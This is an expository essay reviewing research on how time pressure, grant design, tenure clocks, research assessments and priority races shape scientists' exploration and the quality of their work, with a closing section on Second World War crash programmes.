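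This check is weaker than it looks, because a manager is unlikely to wait five years before giving a good engineer an urgent job. The judges assessed the previous five years' work, so the study also shows how recent performance correlated with current pressure. Those correlations were higher, at 0.32 in 1965 and 0.20 in 1970. If able people attracted some of the urgent work, we would expect such correlations, but pressure that had already lasted several years could also produce them.

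Past performance does not explain the whole result, however. The correlations of 1965 pressure with earlier usefulness (0.32) and later usefulness (0.49) set a lower limit on what remains after holding earlier usefulness constant:

√(0.49² − 0.32²) / √(1 − 0.32²) ≈ 0.39

The limit applies however closely people's earlier and later usefulness scores were related, but it does not rule out differences in ability that the earlier scores missed. For example, a supervisor might have spotted a promising newcomer in 1965, given them urgent projects before they had much of a record, and then ranked them as useful in 1970 because they had completed those projects.

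A comparison between laboratories avoids part of this problem because it doesn't depend on who gets the urgent jobs within each one. If pressure itself made scientists perform better, laboratories under more pressure should perform better overall. Hall and Lawler (1971), whose work Andrews and Farris describe, found no significant relationship between time pressure and performance across 22 laboratories. A sample that small could easily miss a modest benefit. Still, the NASA result is weak evidence that a manager could improve research by adding deadlines.

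### Creativity from day to day

Another way to reduce the problem is to follow the same people through busy and quiet days. Amabile, Hadley and Kramer (2002), in *Creativity Under the Gun*, analysed more than 9,000 daily diary entries by 177 people on project teams in seven US companies, looking for signs of creative thinking. People were less likely to think creatively on days when they felt great time pressure, and the effect carried over to the following days. They often felt more creative on the high-pressure days, which is a reason to be cautious about scientists' own accounts of working well under pressure.

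The main exception was when people could concentrate on one problem without interruption and believed the urgency was real. A crash programme might create those conditions, but a week of unrelated small deadlines would not. However, the diaries record creative thinking rather than the choice of projects. A team that spends a month carrying out a risky idea may have few new thoughts on any given day.

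Yu and Wang (2022), in *Dual Influencing Paths of Time Pressure on Employee Creativity*, studied 342 pairs of supervisors and employees at three points in time and found evidence of opposite effects. Time pressure was associated with more burnout and, through it, lower creativity ratings. It was also associated with higher ratings through job crafting, in which employees reshape their own tasks. The net effect in a workplace may therefore depend on how much freedom people have to rearrange their work.

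The results also depend on which kind of performance researchers measure. *Time Pressure, Performance, and Productivity* (2012), a review of research on groups, distinguishes how well people do a task from how much they produce in the time they spend. It concludes that time pressure generally worsens performance by limiting people's capacity for thought. The distinction might help reconcile the diaries with the NASA study. A supervisor looking back over five years can see how much a person finished, but may know little about the ideas that person had no time to pursue.

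### The last days before a deadline

Patent applications offer a much larger sample of work done to a deadline. According to Drexel LeBow's *How Deadlines Affect Overall Work Quality*, *Deadlines, Workflows, Task Sorting, and Work Quality*, by Balasubramanian, Lee and Sivadasan, combined patent records with surveys of inventors and interviews with patent attorneys. Filings bunched at the ends of months, and month-end applications were more complex and of lower quality than others. Quality differed more on measures of how people had done the work than on measures of its outcome.

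Here, the selection involves tasks as well as people. Complex applications tend to be filed close to the deadline, so comparing them with simpler ones could confuse the effects of complexity with those of haste. Balasubramanian and colleagues also estimated that the month-end deadlines made people finish only slightly sooner. Law firms may have gained more through working capital, the money a business needs for daily operations. These findings don't show that inventors chose safer projects, because an application describes an invention that already exists.

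Bunching also depends on how an organisation sets its targets. *Deadlines Versus Continuous Incentives*, by Frakes and Wasserman, examined a 2011 reform at the US Patent and Trademark Office, where examiners had two-week quotas. The office added bonuses based on how long applications had been waiting, measured daily. The rush at the end of each quota period shrank substantially. The data covered more than 7 million applications, according to *Deadline Effects on Productivity*, a summary from the US National Bureau of Economic Research. Examiners assess other people's inventions, so the result concerns the pace of routine expert work.

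The direct measurements of researchers come from a very small group. Hasan, Zaman and colleagues (2023), in *Sympathetic Activation in Deadlines of Deskbound Research*, monitored ten academics at the University of Houston, from doctoral students to full professors. Eight were finishing papers and two proposals, and all had rated the deadline as important. A thermal camera recorded perspiration around the nose, a sign of bodily arousal, on the two days leading up to the deadline and on two ordinary working days.

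Arousal was mostly above each person's resting level on all four days, and the deadline did not measurably raise it. Arousal was higher on days when people spent more time reading and writing, used their phones more or took more frequent breaks. With ten people and 40 days of observation, the study could have missed a moderate effect. Hasan and colleagues did not measure the quality of the work or how people had chosen it. They noted that researchers facing a deadline are often organising and presenting what they already know. Any decision to avoid a risky project because of the deadline would have come months earlier.

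Heuritsch (2018), in *Insights into the effects of indicators on knowledge production in Astronomy*, interviewed nine people at Leiden Observatory in the Netherlands: four faculty members, two postdocs, a doctoral student and two master's students. They had gone into astronomy out of curiosity and judged the quality of science by whether it was true. But they described pressure to publish, which Heuritsch links to premature papers, results that are hard to replicate and risk aversion.

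Competition for jobs helps explain the pressure. Between 2010 and 2015, the number of doctoral students at the observatory grew by 83% and the number of postdocs by 50%, while the outside board that evaluated the observatory warned that too few faculty positions were opening. An astronomer on a temporary contract needs results before the next job application, which is more like working with a short time horizon than rushing to meet a submission date. Heuritsch had no comparison group free of this pressure, so the interviews can't show how much more risk the same astronomers would take with longer contracts.

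## Grants, review cycles and tenure clocks

Many scientists, like the younger astronomers at Leiden, depend on contracts or grants that will soon end. A funder or employer decides how long to pay them and what they must show before the money runs out, and both decisions affect whether an uncertain project is worth starting.

### Rewarding late success

Manso (2011), in *Motivating Innovation*, treated the choice between exploration and exploitation as a problem of how to pay someone. In his model a person works for two periods, each of which ends in success or failure. The conventional method succeeds with a known probability p. The new method has a lower expected probability, q, but one success with it would raise the estimate to r, which is higher than p. Someone choosing freely should try the new method first, and go back to the conventional one after a failure, if

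q + qr + (1 − q)p > 2p

Suppose that p is 0.5, q is 0.4 and r is 0.8. Over two periods, trying the new method first produces 1.02 successes on average, compared with 1.00 from using the conventional method twice. With only one period left, the conventional method is better, averaging 0.5 successes compared with 0.4.

Manso then added a funder who sees the results but not which method the person used, or whether they worked at all. A bonus for early success would encourage people to use the conventional method, which succeeds more often in the first period. Two successes in a row are better evidence of exploration, since explorers in the example achieve them 32% of the time and exploiters 25%. The cheapest contract that motivates exploration therefore pays nothing for early success and rewards success in the second period. A person who fails and then succeeds earns more than one who succeeds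 and then fails. If the new method is very likely to fail at first, the contract may include a bonus for early failure, because failure is then better evidence than success that the person tried it.

Offering one short contract after another costs a funder nothing extra when the goal is exploitation, but it makes exploration more expensive to fund. If the new method takes enough extra effort, no series of short contracts will persuade anyone to try it. The threat of dismissal after an early failure discourages idleness but also pushes people towards the conventional method, so whether it helps depends on which problem is worse.

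Azoulay and colleagues extended the model to compare grants for projects with grants for people. In the example above, a scientist who must commit to one project for both periods can expect 0.8 successes from the new project, and so will choose the conventional one. A scientist who can change course after a failure can expect 1.02 successes from starting with the new project, and so will try it. Both have the same two periods, so their choices differ only because the second scientist is free to abandon a failed idea.

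Ederer and Manso (2013), in *Is Pay for Performance Detrimental to Innovation?*, tested the contract in laboratory experiments with 379 people. In the main one, participants ran a computerised lemonade stand for 20 periods, choosing its location, recipe and price. A letter from the previous manager described a strategy that worked well in the business district and mentioned that he had never tried anywhere else. The best location was in fact the school, but it needed a very different recipe and a lower price. The groups differed only in their contracts:

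| Contract | Share who ended in the best location |
|---|---|
| Half the profits from all 20 periods | 40% |
| A fixed wage | 60% |
| Half the profits from the last ten periods only | 80% |
| The same, but the game ends after ten periods if profits are low | 45% |
| The same, with a payment if the game ends early | 65% |

People on a fixed wage explored a lot but less systematically: 55% kept careful records of what they had tried, compared with 82% of those on the exploration contract, which paid only for the last ten periods. People who earned a share of the profits throughout mostly adjusted the old manager's recipe. Adding a review halfway through removed most of the exploration contract's benefit, even though anyone who passed had just as long to play. The sessions lasted about an hour and involved no scientists, but contracts were assigned at random, so natural explorers could not choose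 the one that suited them.

### Howard Hughes investigators and NIH grantees

The Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), a private US non-profit that funds biomedical research, runs a programme with many of the features of Manso's contract. Azoulay and colleagues studied 73 scientists whom HHMI appointed between 1993 and 1995, mostly for five-year terms. HHMI lets its investigators choose and change their own projects. The first review was lenient. About 15% of investigators lost their appointment, and those with better publication records were no more likely to keep it. The second review was tougher, and publications did matter. Anyone who fails a review gets two more years of money to find other support. The NIH, by contrast, funded specific projects. Its panels often wanted a great deal of preliminary evidence, and the money stopped if they declined to renew a grant.

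The comparison group was 393 life scientists who had won prestigious early-career prizes, such as the Pew Scholarship, and who still depended on other funders, chiefly the NIH. Azoulay and colleagues used each scientist's earlier publications, NIH funding, field, degree and gender to estimate the probability, P, that HHMI would have appointed them. They gave each prizewinner a weight proportional to P/(1 − P), so a prizewinner with an even chance of appointment counted nine times as much as one with a 10% chance. The researchers left out four investigators whose records were too strong to match and 45 prizewinners who had almost no chance of appointment. They compared how much each group's output changed between 1986–1994 and 1998–2006.

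The estimates vary widely with the method. The first column of figures below compares the output of investigators and prizewinners without weighting. The second, also unweighted, compares changes within each scientist's career. The third, which Azoulay and colleagues prefer, adds the weights.

| Papers published | Unweighted difference | Unweighted change | Weighted change |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | +52% | +19% | +39% |
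| Among the most cited 5% | +108% | +34% | +55% |
| Among the most cited 1% | +162% | +44% | +97% |

In all three columns, the advantage is greatest for the most cited papers, as one would expect if the investigators were taking bigger risks. The two groups' output remained close for three years after appointment, and the investigators pulled ahead only after four or five. An evaluator who looked at the programme after three years would therefore have concluded that it made no difference. Some investigators told Azoulay and colleagues that they had waited for their first renewal before branching out.

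Investigators also published 35% more flops, judged against their own earlier papers. Azoulay and colleagues see this as evidence that HHMI does more than pick talented people, because talent alone should not make them start failing more often. But the investigators wrote more papers of every kind. In estimates that weight the groups in a similar way, their total output was about 25% higher and their flops 31% to 37% higher, so the chance that any one paper would flop rose only slightly.

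The evidence on subject matter is mixed. After appointment, the keywords on investigators' papers overlapped about 10% less with those on their earlier papers, and a wider range of journals cited their work. Their keywords were also slightly newer. The blog Nintil interprets the estimate as a difference of 0.027 years, or about ten days. If the figure is proportional, like the estimates for publications, the difference is closer to eight months. Both are small compared with the average keyword's age of about 23 years. The investigators seem to have moved away from their own earlier subjects more than they moved to subjects new to science.

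### Selection, money and prestige

Weighting can correct only for recorded differences. Before appointment, the average investigator had already published 8.5 papers among the most cited 1%, compared with 3.7 for the average prizewinner. The jury also examined nominees' plans in depth, and the statistical model accounts for only about 16% of the variation in who was appointed. Nintil compares the problem to picking fund managers by their past returns, because some managers with excellent records were lucky rather than skilled and do worse afterwards. If HHMI's jury could tell skill from luck, its choices would have outperformed scientists with similar records even without the award. The prizewinners' output of highly cited papers did decline in the later years.

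Nintil puts more trust in the unweighted change, which is less than half as large for the most cited papers. The weakness of that estimate is that it assumes the two groups would otherwise have followed parallel paths. Investigators had been unusually productive just before HHMI chose them. The unweighted estimate is too low if that productivity was a temporary peak, and too high if it was part of a continuing rise.

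Money is another possible explanation. HHMI gave its investigators generous research budgets, and Azoulay and colleagues acknowledge that the investigators published no more papers per dollar than NIH grantees. Prestige probably matters less. In a separate study, Azoulay, Stuart and Wang checked whether other scientists cited investigators' old papers more often after the appointment, and found a very modest effect. HHMI laboratories may also have attracted more adventurous students. The 73 investigators trained 83 future winners of early-career prizes, while the 393 prizewinners trained 90.

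Even if the award itself made the difference, the study cannot show how much of the effect came from longer funding. Azoulay and colleagues described the typical NIH grant as lasting three years, a figure based on grants going back to the 1970s. According to Nintil, grants that short were uncommon by 2011, and five years was normal. Renewal rates differed more than grant lengths. About 85% of investigators kept their HHMI appointment at the first review, whereas Nintil puts the initial chance of renewing an NIH grant at around 30%.

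### Randomised hypothetical grants

Myers and Tham (2023), in *Money, Time, and Grant Design*, avoided the selection problem by asking professors about a hypothetical grant whose terms varied at random. They surveyed 4,175 research-active professors at about 150 major US institutions, in every broad field from medicine to the humanities. Each read about a sudden award of $100,000 to $2 million, lasting two to ten years, which they could spend on any research they liked. They then picked from a list of five the two most important changes the award would allow them to make.

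Overall, 61% chose to enlarge ongoing projects, 53% to pursue riskier ones, 36% to work faster, 33% to pursue projects less related to their current work and 17% to make their work more accurate or reliable. Doubling the length of the grant reduced the share who would work faster by about 4 percentage points. It had no clear effect on risk-taking on average, but the effect was about 7 points higher for tenured professors, who have permanent posts, than for the rest. Myers and Tham conclude that longer grants encourage risk-taking only among people with job security.

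Funders seldom double the length of a grant. Changes of 15% to 30% are closer to what they consider, and Myers and Tham estimate that these would move the share of professors choosing a given strategy by only 1 to 2 percentage points. In 2015 the NIH introduced a grant that lasted roughly 30% longer than its standard one and paid somewhat less. Myers and Tham estimate that moving a professor from the standard grant to the longer one would change the chance of choosing a given strategy by about 1 percentage point.

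Larger grants made professors more likely to expand their existing work. They may also have made professors less likely to go in new directions, but the evidence for this is weaker. Myers and Tham suggest that new projects may depend on scarce inputs, such as a suitable postdoc, that professors cannot get quickly even with more money. If extra money mostly goes into existing projects, HHMI's larger budgets are a poor explanation for why the investigators in the HHMI study changed subjects, although they could still explain much of the growth in output.

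In a second exercise, professors compared a shorter grant of a stated size with a longer one, and said how large the longer one would have to be for them to value the two equally. Myers and Tham modelled the value of a grant as

V = αA^γ D^(1−γ)

where A is the amount, D is the duration, α varies between researchers and γ measures the relative importance of money. Their estimate of γ was about 0.8, which makes a 1% increase in money worth nearly four times as much as a 1% increase in time. The average professor would give up about $50,000 for an extra year. For a grant of about $780,000 that lasts three and a half years, this means accepting around 7% less money for 29% more time.

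The professors were answering hypothetical questions, and only 3.3% of the people Myers and Tham contacted completed the survey. To check for bias, Myers and Tham randomised the reminders and rewards for taking part, and respondents closely resembled non-respondents in their publications and funding. More fundamentally, each professor could interpret "riskier" differently.

### One grant and a whole career

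A large effect of HHMI appointment and a tiny effect of grant length can both be real, because the two studies compared different things. HHMI offered freedom, money, feedback and a good chance of renewal together. Myers and Tham varied only the size and length of a single award, and every version came with the freedom to work on anything. If freedom matters most, as it did in the two-period example, a longer grant would add little because all their respondents already had that freedom. Having it may also be one reason more than half of them chose riskier projects.

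The worked example of a two-year test suggests another reason to expect longer grants to have a small average effect. A researcher working alone should run that test only with more than seven years left, so lengthening a grant from three years to four does not change the best choice. The extra year makes a project worthwhile only if it was already close to being so. An HHMI investigator with five years of funding and an 85% chance of five more is usually above the seven-year threshold. According to Nintil, the median investigator ends up with 16 years of support.

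Professors also seldom depend on one grant. On average, those in the survey had about $430,000 guaranteed for the next five years and expected to raise another $550,000. Someone who expects new money when the current grant ends has little reason to pay for an extra year of it, so $50,000 does not measure what professors would pay for ten secure years. Few would have been offered such a long grant before. Of some 222,000 grants to these institutions between 2000 and 2012, less than 1.5% were both longer than six years and smaller than $1 million.

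The earliest deadline that a scientist cannot postpone usually matters most. An assistant professor with a seven-year grant still has to produce results in three years if the tenure decision is three years away. This would explain why longer grants did not change the risks that untenured professors said they would take. It also implies that funders who want young scientists to explore may achieve little by changing their own deadlines while universities keep their tenure deadlines.

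Differences in who applies could still account for much of what funders see. Myers and Tham think that the terms of a grant affect who applies more than they affect what the winners do. They also found that the professors most willing to accept less money for more time tended to be more averse to risk and less able to raise money elsewhere, so a long, small grant might attract cautious applicants.

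The NIH Director's Pioneer Award, a five-year grant for exceptionally innovative scientists, gives some idea of how much people would explore without special support. Nintil describes an evaluation of 35 early winners, whose work experts rated above that of similar scientists with standard grants. But the winners had stronger records than the unsuccessful finalists, and ordinary grants would generally have produced more citations for the same total cost. Of the applicants the NIH turned down, 80% pursued the proposed research at least in part, and 24% pursued all of it. Most of these ideas could start without the award, though many applicants presumably worked on them more slowly or on a smaller scale.

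The evidence suggests that an extra year or two on an ordinary grant is unlikely to produce much more exploration. The case for a decade of secure support is stronger, but it depends heavily on a single comparison, and selection effects could have inflated the difference it found.

### Before and after tenure

Tenure is the clearest example of a deadline being removed. A US university typically hires an assistant professor for a fixed probationary period, then either grants a permanent post or ends the appointment. *Tenure and Research Trajectories* (Tripodi, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) tracks 12,611 academics in 15 disciplines who received tenure between 2012 and 2015, from five years before the decision to five years after.

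Publication rates rose steeply before tenure and usually peaked in the year before it. They then stayed high in laboratory sciences such as biology and chemistry, but fell in mathematics, economics, business, sociology and political science. The turning point moved with the tenure date, whether people received tenure six or fourteen years after their PhD. Researchers from similar PhD programmes who went to Europe or to US government laboratories showed no such turning point, so the deadline evidently affects how much people publish.

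Tenure's effect on exploration is harder to establish. About two-thirds of the academics took up at least one new topic in the five years after tenure, while nearly all continued with at least one old topic. Tripodi and colleagues also looked for work that was new to science as a whole, by checking whether papers cited unusual combinations of earlier work. After tenure, the share of novel papers rose, and the share of papers among the most cited 5% in their field fell. Both changes are consistent with people taking more risks when their jobs are secure.

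But novelty rose gradually, without the obvious break at tenure seen in publication rates. Some delay would be expected even if tenure were the cause, because projects started after tenure may take years to publish. A gradual rise could equally come from experience, larger networks or age, and the comparisons with researchers outside the tenure system mainly concern output rather than novelty. Tripodi and colleagues describe their results as correlational.

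The fall in highly cited papers after tenure may also have a simpler explanation. Universities grant tenure partly for impressive work, and the study includes only people who received it. Their best work would therefore tend to come before the decision even if tenure changed nothing.

Comparing only papers published after tenure partly avoids this difficulty. Among the roughly 5,000 academics who started a new topic, papers on the new topic were more novel and more likely to be highly cited than papers that continued the old ones. These academics may have been running out of good work to do on their old topics. An academic who stays with a declining topic until the tenure decision misses chances to do better work, and their publication count does not reflect that loss. However, the comparison leaves out anyone who tried a new topic and published nothing on it.

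Tenure clocks in the study were not assigned at random, so it cannot test Carnehl and Schneider's prediction that clocks of intermediate length encourage the most thinking. Its results do fit the survey of hypothetical grants, where untenured professors were the group that did not become more willing to take risks when funding lasted longer. Their output also rises as a fixed date approaches.

### National review dates

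The UK government periodically assesses university research to allocate funding, so academics there all face the same deadline. In *Evaluation short-termism in Science*, Groen-Xu, Teixeira and colleagues examined the work that universities submitted to two rounds, the Research Assessment Exercise of 2008 and the Research Excellence Framework (REF) of 2014. According to Times Higher Education's *REF cycles ‘force academics to rush out poorer quality research’*, the data covered about 400,000 publications. There were 35% more publications dated 2007, just before the first deadline, than dated 2008, when the next cycle began.

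This pattern, like the month-end rush of patent applications, concerns when people finish work, not which projects they choose. The data include only work that universities submitted, so some of the jump could reflect which publications they selected. Hill (2018), in *In response*, rejected the claim that the REF encourages academics to rush out poorer research, arguing that there was no evidence for it.

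The published version, *Short-term incentives of research evaluations* (2023), is more cautious. It concludes that the deadlines probably discourage investment in quality and in long-term topics, and that funders might need to balance them with other incentives for exploratory work. Queen Mary University of London's *REF pushes academics to churn out lower quality research new study shows* reports that the same researchers published more steadily in years they spent outside the UK. This comparison helps separate the effect of the deadline from the researchers' own habits. However, they may have moved at unusual points in their careers, and publishing more steadily does not necessarily mean doing more exploratory work.

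Groen-Xu expects the harm to depend on how long research takes in each field. A review every five years may make little difference to projects in a fast-moving field such as computer science, but it can badly disrupt projects that need longer. She also thinks reviews can be too infrequent, because researchers may then slacken or keep ambitious projects going after they have failed. Assessors who set one date for every discipline are therefore likely to give some researchers too little time and others too much.

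## Races to publish first

Unlike academics under national review, a scientist racing to publish first does not know when the deadline falls, and there may be no rival at all. Each extra month of work improves the result but also gives someone else another month to finish first.

### Choosing when to publish

The economists Hill and Stein (2025), in *Race to the Bottom*, model this choice for two scientists who have the same idea. Each first decides how much to invest in getting the project started, and more investment makes success more likely. Anyone who succeeds then decides how long to let the project mature before publishing. Neither can see whether or when the other has started. A scientist who works for time m can expect a reward of

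e^(−rm) × P × Q(m) × (expected share of the credit)

P is the project's potential, or the value of a perfectly executed result. Q(m) is quality, the fraction of that potential achieved, which rises with time but more and more slowly. The discount rate, r, is how fast a delayed reward loses value. The runner-up gets some credit, but less than the winner.

If both scientists work for the same length of time, the best moment to publish satisfies

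Q′(m) / Q(m) = r + bL / [Δ(1 − bL)]

Here b is the probability of coming second, L is the fraction of the credit the runner-up loses, and Δ is the largest possible gap between the two start dates, with all gaps equally likely. The left side is the proportional improvement from a little more work, and the right side is the proportional loss from waiting. Scientists therefore publish sooner if a rival is more likely, if the runner-up loses more of the credit, or if the two probably started close together.

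A project's potential does not appear in this condition because it raises the value of careful and hurried work by the same proportion. It matters only at the start, when both scientists invest more in getting a promising project going. That investment makes a race more likely, and the threat of a race makes them hurry. The model therefore predicts that the most important projects will be the most rushed and the worst executed.

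To see the size of the effect, suppose quality is 1 − e^(−m), so a project reaches 63% of its potential after one year and 86% after two. Let r be 5% a year, Δ be one year, and the runner-up's credit be half the winner's.

| Chance that a rival is in the race | Time before publishing | Quality |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3.0 years | 95% |
| 50% | 1.8 years | 84% |
| 100% | 1.3 years | 72% |

In the last row, each scientist wins half the time, as they would if both had worked for three years. Hurrying makes their work worse without giving either an advantage.

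### A test on protein structures

Structural biologists work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins and deposit them in a public archive, the Protein Data Bank. Most grow crystals of a protein, fire X-rays at them and use the resulting pattern to build a model of its structure. Hill and Stein analysed 20,434 of these structures, each the first for its protein in the archive. Their data end in 2018, before AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts protein structures, changed the field.

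| Quantity | How Hill and Stein measured it |
|---|---|
| Potential | Citations predicted from facts known beforehand, such as the type of protein, the organism and the number of earlier papers about it |
| Competition | Whether a second team had already deposited the same or a very similar structure when the first became public |
| Speed | Time from collecting the X-ray data to depositing the structure |
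| Quality | An index combining the sharpness of the X-ray data, the model's fit to data held back for checking, and the share of implausible bond angles |

The speed measure excludes the time spent growing crystals, often the slowest step. The quality measures are unusually good because the archive calculates or checks them itself and they do not depend on how interesting the protein is.

Hill and Stein compared proteins at the 90th percentile of potential with those at the 10th. About 10% of the high-potential proteins were in a race, compared with 6% of the low-potential ones. Teams finished the high-potential proteins about two and a half months sooner, on work that typically took 1.8 years, and the quality was 0.7 standard deviations lower. Among structures from the same lead scientist, the drop in quality still appeared, so careless scientists choosing important proteins can't fully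 explain it, but the difference in speed was no longer statistically clear.

### Whether haste or difficulty lowers quality

Adjusting for protein size reduced the estimated drop in quality by only about 10%. The adjustment helps test whether important proteins are harder to solve, since larger proteins tend to have worse structures.

Better evidence comes from structural-genomics groups, which governments fund to solve a wide variety of proteins and make later work easier. These groups publish papers on only 19% of their structures, compared with 83% for other scientists, so they have less reason to fear a rival. If structures of high-potential proteins were worse only because those proteins are harder to solve, quality should fall by the same amount in both groups. It fell by about 0.26 standard deviations in the structural-genomics groups and 0.65 among other scientists. The difference,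 about 0.4, is Hill and Stein's preferred estimate of the effect of competition. Using the same method, they estimate that competition made scientists finish high-potential proteins more than four months sooner.

This reasoning assumes that hidden difficulties affect both groups equally, which could be wrong because the structural-genomics groups mostly chose simpler and less studied proteins. But the two groups' work was similar in quality when potential was low and diverged only as potential rose, which fits an effect of racing better than a general difference in skill. If the structural-genomics groups also worried a little about rivals, the estimate is too low.

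Hill and Stein also ran a randomised survey of 309 structural biologists. Those who imagined a project bound for a top journal put the chance of a rival at 72%, compared with 57% for a project bound for a middling one. In another question, people told that a rival was very likely said they would finish in 11 months, compared with 17 months for those told that a rival was unlikely. The first group also planned slightly fewer checks, such as repeating key experiments. Their score for care was only 3.4% lower, but people may be reluctant to admit to being less careful. Hill and Stein put the same questions to scientists in other fields, from ecology to optics, and found that the threat of a rival shortened planned projects in all of them and reduced planned checks in most.

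### Paying for the same work twice

Rushed work does little harm if other people can add to it. Hill and Stein give the example of the ornithologist Charles Sibley, who in 1960 published a survey of egg proteins from more than 700 species of bird. If he had published half of it a year early, someone else could have contributed the remaining species. Other people can't easily add to a blurred protein structure, because improving it usually means growing new crystals and starting again.

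A rough structure may be enough to understand what a protein does, but designing a drug around it takes more detail. The X-ray data behind about 35% of the structures from outside the structural-genomics groups were not sharp enough to meet one common threshold for drug design. Later teams closed about three-quarters of the quality gap that Hill and Stein attribute to racing. When a better version appeared, it came an average of 3.1 years after the original, while racing had saved only a few months.

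Hill and Stein estimate that improving rushed protein structures has cost between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion since 1971. The low figure is for the 18,963 repeat structures that clearly improved quality, at $80,000 each, and the high figure is for all 54,816 repeats, at $160,000 each. At their preferred cost of $120,000, the range is $2.3 billion to $6.6 billion. The upper figures are probably too high, since scientists also solve a protein again for other reasons, such as to see it bound to a different molecule. The estimate also leaves out any benefit from having the first version sooner. Even so, the low figure is about half the cost of the Human Genome Project, and it covers only one problem in one field.

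### The cost of coming second

Hill and Stein (2025), in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, measured what the losers of these races lost. They found 1,611 races between 1999 and 2017 in which a team had already deposited its structure when a rival's became public. In one, scientists at Leiden University collected their X-ray data seven months before a team at the University of California, Irvine, but the Irvine team deposited its structure a week before they did. The Irvine paper appeared in *Science* and received 52 citations in five years, while Leiden's appeared in the *Journal of Molecular Biology* and received 39.

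On average, the losing project was 2.6 percentage points less likely to be published and about 20% less likely to appear in a leading journal. It received 21% fewer citations, or 44% of the pair's total. Winners had slightly stronger reputations, but adjusting for this barely changed the results.

Losing also affected careers. Over the next five years, scientists on the losing teams received 20% fewer citations for their other work. The gap was 34% for those who had been publishing for seven years or less and 16% for the rest. A young scientist on a short contract therefore has more reason than a professor to worry about losing a race.

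### Exaggerated fear

Hill and Stein then asked 822 structural biologists to imagine that they had just finished a very promising project. They estimated the chance that a rival would publish before them, and what would happen to their paper if one did. The last column below covers the races most like the imagined one, which were for top journals and in which the loser learned of the rival soon after depositing.

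| | Biologists' estimate | All projects | Most similar cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that a rival publishes first | 27% | 3% | 8% |
| Chance of still publishing after losing | 67% | 85% | 98% |
| Citations lost by coming second | 59% | 21% | 14% |

The two errors compound. Multiplying the chance of losing by the citations at stake gives an expected loss of about 16% using the biologists' estimates, but about 1% using the records.

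In the race model, scientists respond to the risk they perceive. With the same settings as before, biologists acting on their own estimates of b and L would publish after 1.6 years, at 81% of the project's potential. If they used the figures for the most similar cases, they would wait 2.9 years and reach 94%. A perceived deadline can therefore do harm even when it is exaggerated, because scientists who cut corners to beat a rival publish weaker work whether or not the rival exists.

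The protein data are consistent with this. About nine in ten high-potential structures were not in a late-stage race, yet their quality was lower on average. After adjusting for size, structures that were in a race were hardly any worse than the rest. Hill and Stein's explanation is that an actual race is a poor guide to the threat scientists felt while they were working. The lack of a direct link between races and quality is still a weakness, and the causal case depends largely on the structural-genomics comparison and the randomised survey.

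The biologists may also have been less mistaken than the table suggests. The records include only rivals who solved nearly the same protein and published in the last few months of a project. A scientist might also fear a rival who publishes earlier or answers a related question. Only 9% of the people Hill and Stein contacted replied, and the most anxious may have been the most likely to reply. The citation figures also leave out damage to later careers. But these problems would have to explain a very large gap between the biologists' estimates and the records, and telling scientists the real odds would cost far less than lengthening their grants.

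### Rushing and exploring

This evidence concerns quality and speed more than exploration. Nearly everyone in the data was applying an established technique to a known protein, which is exploitation whether or not there is a race. Scientists in the model also cannot choose between a familiar method and an untried one, so the results do not test March's idea that a contest with many competitors rewards risky approaches.

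Races may be weakest where research is most exploratory. Hill and Stein's predictions depend on scientists agreeing about which projects are promising, which they note is less likely when people are trying to open new lines of inquiry. Capecchi, for instance, had little reason to fear that many rivals would pursue an idea his reviewers doubted. Agreed targets could still narrow a field if they draw people away from questions that nobody else is asking.

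The closest evidence on exploration comes from teams that learned they had lost the race while still working on their own structures. They took 1.4 years longer to publish than teams that lost after depositing. Their papers more often covered several proteins, and their titles were less likely to mention structure and more likely to mention function or mechanism. These teams seem to have broadened their work after losing. They also had more freedom to do so than teams that had already deposited, because the archive makes a deposited structure public within a year. The data do not include teams that gave up without depositing anything.

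### Changing the reward for coming first

Racing can also spread through a field without anyone deciding to cut corners. In the simulation in *Competition for priority harms the reliability of science but reforms can help* (Tiokhin, Yan and Morgan, 2021), the priority rule led to smaller samples. This happened because scientists who collected more data took longer, so a rival was more likely to publish first, and each new generation tended to copy the most successful scientists of the last. *Competition for novelty reduces information sampling in a research game* reports a similar effect in a laboratory experiment with people.

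One remedy is scoop protection, under which a journal will publish a finding even if a rival has just published the same one. eLife and the PLOS journals have adopted versions of it. Scoop protection led to larger samples in the simulation, and it would reduce L in Hill and Stein's model. Journals have considerable power over the citation penalty for being scooped, since nearly three-quarters of it disappeared when Hill and Stein compared winners and losers published in the same journal. But Tiokhin warns in Biocompare's *Scoop Protection Helps Ensure Reliability of Science* that such policies are not enough on their own.

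Structural biologists once had a stronger protection, a custom that let whoever first crystallised a protein solve its structure without competition. In Hill and Stein's model, a rule like this ends the race once the uncertain part of the work is over, so the winner can do the rest carefully. The custom broke down as the field grew and unsolved structures became scarcer.

Increasing the time needed to set up a study also improved reliability in the simulation, because it penalised scientists who ran many small studies. Tiokhin and colleagues suggest that requiring scientists to register their plans in advance might have this effect, and that faster journal decisions might have the opposite effect. But longer set-up times could discourage exploration under a deadline. In the worked example of a lone researcher testing a new line, each month added to the test raised the time needed to justify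 the test by three and a half months.

In the simulations, larger rewards for negative results led to smaller samples. *What institutional reforms will make science more efficient and reliable?*, an essay about the project, explains that the rewards did not depend on how informative a study was, so scientists could do well by running small studies that found nothing, often because they had missed a real effect. This complicates the case for paying people whose exploration fails, because a funder would also need to check that the test could have detected a success.

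## Crash programmes in the Second World War

By October 1941, two months before the United States entered the Second World War, government military research already involved 78% of the country's top physicists and 52% of its top chemists. The Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD) was responsible for this research, and its work on nuclear fission led to the atomic bomb. The war shifted American science as a whole towards applying existing knowledge, but urgency led managers inside the bomb project to pursue several unproven methods at once.

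### An agency for applied research

In June 1940, Vannevar Bush, then president of the Carnegie Institution of Washington, persuaded President Roosevelt to set up a committee for military research. *The World War II Crisis Innovation Model* (Gross and Sampat, 2022) describes how this committee of eight grew into the Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD), which had about 1,500 personnel at its peak. OSRD contracted out research instead of doing it directly, and it placed more than 2,500 contracts with universities and companies. It spent $536 million, or over $9 billion in 2022 prices.

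Bush's first condition for any project was that it would help win the war. He preferred the atomic bomb to advanced rocketry because he thought the bomb was more likely to be ready in time. James Conant, the president of Harvard and one of OSRD's leaders, argued that the time for basic research is before a crisis. Once a crisis had begun, he wrote, "the basic knowledge at hand had to be turned to good account". The worked example of a two-year test leads to much the same conclusion, because basic research often takes longer than a war lasts.

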